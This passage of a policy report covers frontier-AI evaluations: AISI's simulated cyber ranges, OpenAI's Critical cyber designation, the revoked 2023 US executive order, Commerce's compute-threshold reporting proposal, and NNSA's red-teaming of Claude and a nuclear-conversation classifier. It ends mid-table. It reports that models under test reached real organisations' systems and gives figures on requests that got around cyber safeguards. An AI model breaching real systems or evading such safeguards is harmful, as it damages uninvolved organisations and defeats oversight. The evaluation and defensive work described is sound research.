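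The security laboratory Irregular has a suite of such tests called FrontierCyber, which uses real systems and groups challenges by expected difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Socket, a software security company, says in its post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the successful attacks were on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top tier, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with strong protections throughout.

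OpenAI's own assessment was more alarming. Socket reports that Astra found several previously unknown flaws in operating systems and, within 12 hours, wrote a working exploit against a hardened kernel (the kernel is the core of an operating system). OpenAI disclosed the findings but is withholding the product names while the systems may still lack patches. The result is compatible with Irregular's because the two evaluations were separate and "hardened" has no single meaning. But it suggests that Irregular's zero reflects its choice of targets and conditions as well as the model's limits.

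Previously unknown flaws are useful in a test because the model cannot have memorised them. But they make it hard to set a human baseline, since nobody can time an expert on a flaw that no expert has found. The best substitute may be how much scrutiny the software had already received. Finding a new flaw in a heavily inspected operating system is more impressive than finding one in a program that hardly anyone has checked.

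### Simulated networks

An attacker who wants to take over an organisation usually has to do more than break into one program. A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out the remaining steps. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks, built by experts, where the model must complete a chain of attacks across several machines. The Commerce testing centre also runs cyber tests, but the best-documented government range is AISI's "The Last Ones".

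This range simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens per run and recorded how many steps they completed. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, doing so in 3 of its 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps per run, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

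Counting steps lets evaluators compare models that never finish. But the steps are not equally difficult, so a model that completes 16 of the 32 has not necessarily done half the work.

In May 2026, AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower includes the kind of technology that controls industrial equipment. The April version had failed to finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure provided little evidence about whether it could attack industrial ones.

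Both ranges are easier than most real targets. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders are watching, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How many attempts to allow

An attacker can often try again after a failure, so a success rate of 3 in 10 can make eventual success likely. If each run has a 30% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs fail is 0.7^*n*, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^*n*. For ten runs, that is 1 − 0.028, or about 97%.

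The choice of rule can therefore decide whether a model crosses a threshold. If a company treats a model as dangerous when it finishes the range at least once in ten runs, a model with a 30% success rate will almost certainly cross the threshold. If the company instead requires success in most of the ten runs, the same model has only about a 5% chance of crossing it. A threshold based on whether a model "can" carry out an attack is incomplete unless it specifies how many attempts the model gets and how many must succeed. The token budget also matters, because AISI found that models were still making progress on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens.

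Ten runs also leave the success rate very uncertain. Wilson's method, also used for the intervals in the laboratory trial with novices, gives a 95% interval of 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10. The table shows what that range means for an attacker who can try several times.

| True chance of success per run | At least one success in 3 runs | In 5 runs | In 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (bottom of the interval) | 29% | 44% | 68% |
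| 30% (observed rate) | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 60% (top of the interval) | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The improvement between the two checkpoints is uncertain too. The rise from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 is 30 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from −12 to +60. Judging by The Last Ones alone, the newer checkpoint might be no better than the older one. Its success on Cooling Tower, which the older checkpoint never finished, makes a real improvement more likely.

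Repeated failures can also mislead. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten runs and a 59% chance of failing the first five. An evaluator who stopped there might report that the model could not do the task, while an attacker who made 30 attempts would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

These calculations assume that every run is independent and has the same chance of success. That is reasonable for repeated runs on one range, but it fits real attacks less well. If a network has no weakness that the model can find, every attempt will fail. A failed attempt may also alert the defenders, who can lock the attacker out before the next one. But many criminals don't care which company they break into, so they can try a different one each time.

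### Doubling times and outdated tests

AISI summarises progress with a time horizon, which is the time an expert would need for tasks that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 80%. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI therefore expected it to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in AISI's suite.

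The doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. With a doubling time of *d* months, a horizon of *H* grows to *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The horizon would be 2.8 times as long after a year at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second.

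The second estimate is based on few models but does not depend heavily on any one of them. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results for software engineering, a related but broader skill. This agreement makes the estimate more credible, although both sets of tasks are easy to score automatically and may favour skills that models learn quickly.

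At this speed, a fixed set of tasks soon becomes too easy. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours. At AISI's February rate, a model that could reliably do three-hour tasks would need two doublings, or just over nine months, to reach that length. But by May, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the suite's longest tasks every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was doing the same for five of them. Both models were well above the February trend, but AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

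AISI kept the suite usable by capping the budget at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their horizons. The cap makes old and new models comparable, but it increasingly understates what new models can do, because recent models benefit most from extra tokens. Officials need the capped results to follow the trend, but they need a test with a much larger budget to decide whether a model is dangerous.

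Outdated tests also confuse public debate, because two models that both score near the maximum may differ a great deal on harder tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Even if the two models are equally capable, that is not evidence that either is harmless.

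### Zero Energy

AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Zero Energy has stronger protections than The Last Ones and no planted way in. The models had a computer on the network but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

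The range took five months to build, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it. Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, after an unrelated fault cut another short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its runs.

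GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure in Engadget's headline. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429. At the newer model's median cost, ten attempts would total less than $1,700, so money would hardly limit how often an attacker could try. The newer model succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 76% to 100% by Wilson's method, much less uncertain than the earlier results.

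More runs cannot correct for differences between the range and a real network. AISI switched off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security patches. Automated protection was running on the machines, but no security team was responding. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models started inside the network, so the result is little evidence of how they would get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

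Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access, and AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved their results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do on this network, but the result should not be treated as a minimum for real networks, where a security team might stop them.

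Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

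Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Attackers may be using AI more, or victims may have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks.

### OpenAI's Critical designation

In September 2026, before AISI published the Zero Energy results, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High in the company's safety framework. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had temporarily slowed development while it strengthened its protections. In August it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, partly because early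 evidence suggested Astra might reach the Critical level.

The designation is OpenAI's judgement of its own model. Irregular's results provide some outside support, since Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as its predecessor, but it failed against the hardest targets. The Zero Energy results strengthen the case for the designation. Members of the public may not be able to use everything the model can do, because OpenAI released it with safeguards and AISI tested it without them.

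Those safeguards are better than the previous ones but still imperfect. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests meant to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten requests would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real requests are not independent, however, and a persistent user might lose access before succeeding, because OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

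Safeguards of this kind offer little protection once a similar model's weights are public. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag the leading ones by four to six months in cyber ability. He expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. A government may have less than a year to prepare if it learns of a dangerous ability only when a company announces it.

### How cyber tests differ from weapons tests

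A computer can usually grade a cyber test by checking whether the model has the flag, so evaluators can run the same test dozens of times without paying specialists to mark each answer. A plan for making a pathogen, by contrast, needs an expert grader. Evaluators also need fewer state secrets to write a cyber test than a nuclear one, although officials may still want to hide what they are measuring, as with the National Security Agency's classified benchmark under a 2026 executive order.

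Most of these tests measure a model working alone. A model that can carry out a whole attack by itself depends much less on its user's skill than the models in the biology trial did. But AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the Zero Energy results don't show what a skilled criminal could do with a model, which might be far more than either could do alone.

A high score is also harder to turn into a decision, because defenders need the same ability. If a developer withholds a model that finds unknown flaws, software companies lose a way to repair their products, and attackers may still get a comparable model a few months later. If the developer releases it to everyone, attackers may use the flaws before most organisations install patches. The test measures the model's capability, but the balance between attack and defence also depends on who gets access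 first and how quickly defenders act. Haigh advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, which many would struggle to do.

Cyber tests can also cause the harm they are meant to measure, unlike tests that only ask a model questions about pathogens. A model trying to break into a simulated company may attack a real one if the simulation is connected to outside networks. In several incidents in 2026, models under test reached the systems of real organisations. OpenAI has since required isolated environments, restricted network access and broader monitoring for work on Astra and its other cyber models.

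Isolating a model from the internet makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker can look up documentation and download tools. Evaluators can copy some of those resources into the test environment in advance, but they have to guess what the model will need.

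## The revocation of January 2025 and the reporting rule it ended

On 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had instructed agencies to build tests, study CBRN risks and collect information from AI companies. Revoking an order does not undo what officials have already done under it or remove powers they hold from other sources. The company reporting requirement in section 4.2 was the mandate most vulnerable to revocation, because the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make reporting routine but had not finished it.

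### Two orders in four days

*Executive Order 14148* (2025) revokes 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The 2023 AI order is the 59th on the list and takes up one line. In the opening section, Trump complains about diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but does not mention AI. He told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate.

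Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order in January 2025, but he gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. The 2024 memorandum on AI therefore wasn't revoked with the order, and it stayed in effect until June 2026.

The White House gave its reasons for dropping the AI order on 23 January, in *Executive Order 14179* (2025). Trump wrote in its introduction that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but none of its operative sections revokes anything. Section 5 orders a second review, this time by the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* likewise describes Executive Order 14179 as a follow-up to the repeal that directs reviews of agencies' work.

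The reviewers had to look for actions under the 2023 order that conflicted with or obstructed a new policy, which was to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If the changes could not be made immediately, they had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

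This standard left room for testing to continue. National security was part of the policy, so an agency could argue that testing whether a model helps people make nerve agents served the policy. A requirement that companies file reports would have been harder to defend, because critics could easily describe it as an obstacle to AI development.

Trump set no deadline for finishing the review and did not require anyone to publish the results. He did set deadlines for other work, such as 60 days for revising two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. A testing programme that attracted no attention might never have received a formal decision.

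### What can outlive an order

Finished reports are the least vulnerable to revocation. A later president can take a study off a government website, but the officials who read it still know what it found. Updates are more vulnerable because someone has to keep doing the work. For example, the 2023 order required yearly assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure. Revocation removed that requirement, though the first assessments could stay in use.

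A final regulation also stays in force until the agency changes it, which usually means publishing a proposal, taking comments and giving reasons. Trump's instruction to act "consistent with applicable law" allows for this. In January 2025, for example, Biden's Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on exports of advanced AI chips, known as the AI diffusion rule. The new administration said it planned to repeal the rule, but Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still lists the rescission among the department's pending rulemakings in September. Officials can decline to enforce a rule in the meantime, but they or their successors can reverse that decision until the rule is repealed.

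Revoking the 2023 order did not cancel existing agreements and contracts, which continue on their own terms. This includes any testing agreement that the order encouraged an agency to sign with an AI company, although either side may be able to withdraw. The revocation did not itself remove any funding, because funding comes from Congress and the order provided none.

An office can survive the revocation if it rests on some other authority, as the Commerce testing centre did. Both of Trump's January orders contain a standard clause preserving the authority that the law gives departments and their heads. Without the old instruction, however, each agency head decides whether to use that authority.

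### How long executive orders last

Political scientists study how long executive orders last using survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. These methods count an order still in force as having lasted at least until now, because leaving it out would make orders seem shorter-lived than they are. Sharece Thrower used them in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) to study executive orders going back to the 1930s. She found that how long an order lasts depends both on the circumstances in which a president issued it and on later politics, including how far the current president's views are from those of the president who signed it.

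The list of 20 January fits the political part of that explanation, since Trump was replacing a president from the other party. It contains 67 executive orders and 11 memoranda. Biden issued at least 159 executive orders (numbers 13985 to 14143), so Trump revoked about 42% of them on his first day. He revoked more later, as the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* shows.

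The median order among the 67 had been in force for three years and eight months. The 2023 order had lasted less than 15 months, and only nine of the others were newer. This suggests that it had unusually little time to produce anything that could outlast it. The figures do not show how long executive orders usually last, because the list contains only orders that Trump chose to revoke and none could be more than four years old.

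The list does not include Executive Order 13603, which matters to company reporting because Commerce relied on it when it began asking AI companies for information. The order, which President Obama signed in 2012, delegates the president's powers under the Defense Production Act to government departments. It remained in force when the White House changed parties in 2017 and 2021, perhaps because presidents of both parties need departments to use the act on their behalf.

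### The survey of January 2024

Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for controlling exports, was responsible for collecting the companies' reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models.

The Bureau already surveyed American industries under the Defense Production Act to study whether they could meet national defence needs. These surveys typically ask about employment, supply chains and production. The survey of AI companies covered the subjects in section 4.2(a), from training plans to red-team results.

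The order required information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide, so on 9 September 2024 the Bureau announced a proposed regulation in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The Federal Register (2024) published the full proposal two days later, and the public had until 11 October to comment.

### What the proposed rule would have required

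Anyone in the United States who was training a large enough model, planned to within six months, or was acquiring a large enough computing cluster would have had to notify the Bureau by email every quarter. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that stopped this kind of work would have had to confirm each quarter, for seven more quarters, that it had nothing to report.

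The questions would have covered the same subjects as the first survey. When the Bureau explained why it needed red-team results, it repeated Biden's interim list of four subjects, which leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also added a broad category for other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks that concern national security. The Bureau attributed this category to section 4.2, but the Federal Register's text of the 2023 order does not contain it. A company might have had to discuss nerve agents or radioactive materials under this category if the Bureau had asked about them.

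Biden had also wanted companies to report results "based on guidance developed by NIST" once that guidance existed, but the text of the proposed regulation refers only to "relevant AI red-team testing", without mentioning NIST or defining "relevant". Companies would have reported whatever tests they had run, by whatever method. The Bureau could have learned that one company's model had passed its biology test and another's had failed, but not which model was more dangerous.

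The public would have learned very little from these surveys, because the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish confidential business information gathered in them unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The Bureau described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked commenters how to collect and store it.

*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommended that the Bureau create a voluntary way for individual employees and third parties to report, and give outside evaluators a larger role. Under the rule, nearly everything the government learned would have come from the company that built the model, a basic weakness that these changes would have reduced.

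### Working through the threshold

The proposed rule applied to any training run that used more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The Bureau specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third, the step AI training repeats most often, counts as two operations.

For most language models, a common approximation gives the total as *C* = 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. The model uses about two operations per parameter to process each token, and the training software uses about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Consider a model with 500 billion parameters:

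- With 30 trillion tokens, training takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold.
- With 40 trillion tokens, it takes 1.2 × 10^26, just above it.

In September 2024, the Bureau thought that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the computing threshold. Two models that xAI released in 2025 probably exceeded it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3 and about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4. These outside estimates could be wrong, but the figure for Grok 3 would have to be more than 4.6 times too high for the model to fall below the threshold.

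The 2023 order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The table compares the two thresholds by how long a computing cluster would take to reach them. The Bureau proposed to cover clusters with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second. The table assumes a cluster at that limit, running at 40% of its maximum because real training never reaches full speed.

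| Training run | Operations | Multiple of the general threshold | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for biological models | 10^23 | 0.001 | 42 minutes |
| General threshold | 10^26 | 1 | 29 days |
| Grok 3 (estimate) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 | 133 days |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | about 5 × 10^26 | about 5 | about 145 days |

A company with such a cluster could cross the biological threshold in less than an hour, but the proposed rule did not include that threshold. The Bureau said it would deal with biological models in a separate survey, so even the finished rule would have left out the specialised models that Biden had singled out as a biosecurity risk.

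The Bureau's proposed rule also counted operations differently from Biden's 2023 order. The order covered any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which suggests a total for the whole model. The proposed rule applied to a "training run" above that amount, and defined training to include both the initial training and later fine-tuning. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 5 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, the total of 1.3 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold, but neither stage would exceed it if each were a separate run. The Bureau would have needed to clarify whether the stages counted as one run, especially as developers began to use more computation in the later stages.

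It dropped Biden's condition that a cluster's machines be in a single data centre, so it would have covered clusters spread over several buildings. It also raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower clusters.

### Why compute is only a proxy

Training compute is a poor measure of danger. Two models trained with the same number of operations can learn very different things if one is trained on millions of chemistry papers and the other on videos of traffic. Developers also keep finding more efficient ways to train. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in three years by one trained with 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the threshold.

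A model's abilities also depend on what happens after training. As in the simulated network attacks, a user who can afford more tokens may get more dangerous work out of the same model, and the total computing used in training does not reflect this.

The biological threshold applies to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, but the 2023 order does not define "primarily." If it means more than half, a model whose training data are 40% genetic sequences would fall under the general threshold, which is a thousand times higher.

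But a developer can calculate compute before training begins, while a test has to wait until the model exists. If the rule had been in force, Commerce would have known about runs the size of Grok 3's before they started, and agencies could have started preparing tests. Compute is also difficult to dispute, while experts can argue for months about whether a test result shows real uplift.

A false alarm under the proposed rule would have mattered less than under a rule that blocked a model's release, because a company whose model crossed the threshold only had to answer questions. It is more worrying that a dangerous model trained with less computing power would not have had to be reported at all. Biden partly anticipated this by telling the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. An update could have added other triggers, such as a high score on a biology test,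 but a developer would then have had to run the test to know whether the rule applied.

### Whether the Defense Production Act reached this far

The 2023 order met political opposition from the start. Republican Senator Ted Cruz dismissed the draft as barriers to innovation presented as safety measures, and the US Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups strongly criticised the order. The legal objection to the reporting duty was that Biden had stretched a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation to supervise a commercial technology.

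The act gives the president broad power to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer it. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, which the act defines to include homeland security. However, the information must serve the act's purposes, and critics could argue that a permanent reporting system for AI safety is neither a study nor about industrial capacity.

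The Bureau answered by connecting each kind of information to defence suppliers. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive with foreign suppliers. The Bureau said the government must know who is building such models and what the models are like to decide whether to support their development. It must also know whether the models are reliable, since an unpredictable model in a weapon could kill people, and whether a foreign power could manipulate or disable them.

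This argument is persuasive for training plans, reliability and security, but less so for the test results most relevant to CBRN risk. Whether a chatbot helps an amateur grow a virus has little bearing on whether a defence contractor should buy it. For these results, the Bureau argued that adversaries might use AI to develop weapons, so the government needed to know whether to invest in countermeasures or in better safeguards against theft and misuse. That is a real defence interest, but by this reasoning almost any information about a dangerous technology would qualify.

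No court decided the question before Trump revoked the order. The Bureau probably had a stronger case for a one-off survey, which resembles the studies the act mentions, than for quarterly reports with open-ended questions.

### The burden on companies

The Bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. This is a small burden for a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

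The estimate may have been too low. The Bureau said its questions "may not be limited to" the subjects it listed, so a company could not know in advance how much it would have to answer. A seven-day limit for clarifications can also be hard to meet if engineers have to repeat a test. And more companies would have had to report as computing became cheaper, unless the Secretary raised the threshold.

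The rule's security risk was more serious than its paperwork burden. The reports to the government would have included where large clusters were, who held the weights of the most powerful models and how companies protected those weights. A spy who obtained the reports could have used them to plan a theft of the models. The act's penalties and confidentiality rules could have deterred officials from leaking the reports, but they would not have stopped a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the database.

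### Neither finished nor clearly withdrawn

Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the 2023 order, 101 days after the comment period ended. The proposal had still been on the Bureau's list of planned regulations a few weeks earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024).

Export Compliance Daily's copy of the spring 2025 agenda still listed the reporting rule under "Final Rule Stage" months after the order was revoked. This is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish it, because the label shows how far a rule has progressed. Commerce later withdrew at least two other rules from the same part of the list, one on ending trade investigations and one on a type of export licence exception.

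There is no sign that the Department of Commerce ever finalised the AI reporting rule, and its formal withdrawal remains unconfirmed. The department's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* covers work expected between November 2025 and October 2026, along with rules completed since the spring 2025 edition. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not mention the reporting rule among the pending, completed or withdrawn items. But the firm summarises only rules that affect international trade and may have left this one out as irrelevant.

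The difference matters little to companies, because a proposed rule isn't binding. It matters more to a future president who wants the reports back. The proposal cited the Defense Production Act, Obama's 2012 order and the 2023 order as its authority. Trump revoked only the 2023 order, which contained the instruction to collect the reports. The Bureau could send AI companies another mandatory survey under the other two, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act's temporary information-gathering powers. A new regulation would take longer, and its drafters would have to decide again whether 10^26 operations is the right reporting threshold.

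## The Department of Energy: nuclear tests and evaluation tools

The Commerce Department lost its instruction to collect company reports before it had finished the rule for doing so. The revocation threatened the Department of Energy's work less, because its main task under the 2023 order was to build tools for testing AI models, and tools already built could still be used. Energy continued the nuclear part of the work after January 2025. Much less public evidence exists about what happened to the biological and chemical parts.

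### Why Energy got the broadest task

The Department of Energy grew out of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and it still looks after the country's nuclear weapons through NNSA. It therefore employs the security-cleared specialists needed to test AI for nuclear risks. Its 17 national laboratories also work on biology and chemistry. In 2020 they pooled their resources to study COVID-19, and the department says a later programme extended that effort to preparing for other biological threats. The department is also responsible for the security of the energy sector, which is why section 4.1(b) of the order included threats to critical infrastructure and energy security.

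The Department of Energy also had computers suited to classified testing. An official cannot type a secret question into an ordinary chatbot, because the company's staff might be able to read it. If the model gave a correct answer about weapon design, that answer would be secret too. The model therefore has to run on a system that only people with security clearances can use. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes separate systems for open science, sensitive but unclassified information, and classified data.

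The order, as published in the Federal Register, allowed the Department of Energy to build the tools "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". This restriction was sensible, because a set of questions that measures how well a model designs weapons could also help someone train a model to design them better.

### What Energy had delivered by July 2024

On the day of the deadline, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported that agencies had finished all their 270-day tasks. It said the Department of Energy had "developed and expanded" its testbeds and evaluation tools, and was using the testbeds to evaluate the safety and security of AI models. Three months later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) added that the department had used the tools to test the risks that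 models posed to nuclear security.

These announcements provide little evidence of what the department built. Their accounts of Energy's work do not name any model, explain how any tool works, describe the plan or mention the guardrails that section 4.1(b) also required.

The claims are harder to judge because not every "testbed" is for testing AI risks. Energy has dedicated AI testbeds at seven laboratories, and many exist to try out new computer hardware, including processors that imitate neurons. Some do address CBRN risk. The U.S. Department of Energy describes using them to red-team models with other agencies, and includes weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity among the risks they study. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) describes the July expansion in terms of hardware, software and privacy technologies, without mentioning weapons, so an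 expanded testbed might have nothing to do with CBRN risk.

Axios also predicted, wrongly, that the order would be much harder for a Trump administration to repeal if agencies completed most of its tasks first. But finishing early gave the Department of Energy time to start using what it had built.

### Red-teaming Claude in a top secret system

The best-documented use is NNSA's testing of Anthropic's Claude models. The testing began in April 2024, before Energy's deadline, and Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made it public on 14 November. NNSA first tested whether people could misuse Claude 3 Sonnet for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. It then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and believed the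 testing was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

Anthropic did not have to take part, because section 4.1(b) gave Energy no right to demand a model. The company had a safety reason to take part, since its own staff could not check the answers. It may also have had a commercial reason. Axios noted that AI companies were competing for government contracts. A company that has already put its model on a top secret system has an advantage when selling to agencies that use such systems.

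Neither Anthropic nor Axios attributes the testing to the 2023 order. But Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios there was a national security need to test AI's ability to "generate outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". Except for the mention of radiological risks, that phrase closely follows section 4.1(b) of the order, which suggests that NNSA saw the testing as part of its task. The work started six months before the 2024 memorandum, which called for classified tests by Energy and other agencies.

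Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and NNSA was still due to test it months later, so at least some of the work came too late to influence the release. Anthropic did not disclose what NNSA found, so the public knows that the test took place but not whether Claude gave useful answers, how NNSA scored them or whether Anthropic changed the model as a result.

The partnership with Anthropic survived the change of president, though Axios had doubted that such partnerships would. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* described the evaluations as continuing and announced a second project, a filter for nuclear conversations. Work on the filter began after a year of red-teaming, so it started in about April 2025, three months after Trump revoked the order.

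### Building a filter without sharing the secrets

The filter is a classifier that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign. A developer normally needs many correctly labelled examples to build one. NNSA could not hand over secret examples, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations with the government.

They got around both problems in stages:

1. NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of indicators, signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of classification that Anthropic's staff could see.
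2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some concerning and some benign.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and the two repeated the cycle.

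This works because recognising a dangerous question requires less secret knowledge than answering it. NNSA can tell a company that a line of questioning is suspicious without revealing the answer. But some of the best indicators may be secret too. If NNSA had to leave those out, the classifier could miss conversations that an NNSA specialist would recognise immediately.

The classifier is also the closest public equivalent to the "model guardrails" that section 4.1(b) required the Department of Energy to develop. It appeared almost 13 months after the deadline, when the requirement was no longer in force.

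### What the classifier's scores mean

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged no benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that the test set had more than 300 prompts.

These figures are enough to estimate how many of the prompts were benign. If *h* is the share of concerning prompts, then:

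0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962

This gives *h* = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. In a set of 300 prompts, about 219 would be concerning and 81 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

Zero false positives in 81 attempts is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as 4.5%, the upper limit of the 95% interval by Wilson's method. Small differences in this rate matter a great deal, because hardly anyone who asks about nuclear subjects is trying to build a weapon. Suppose that 100,000 benign conversations and 20 concerning ones pass through the classifier. It would catch about 19 of the 20, and the number of false alarms would depend on the rate:

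| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flagged conversations that are concerning |
|---|---|---|
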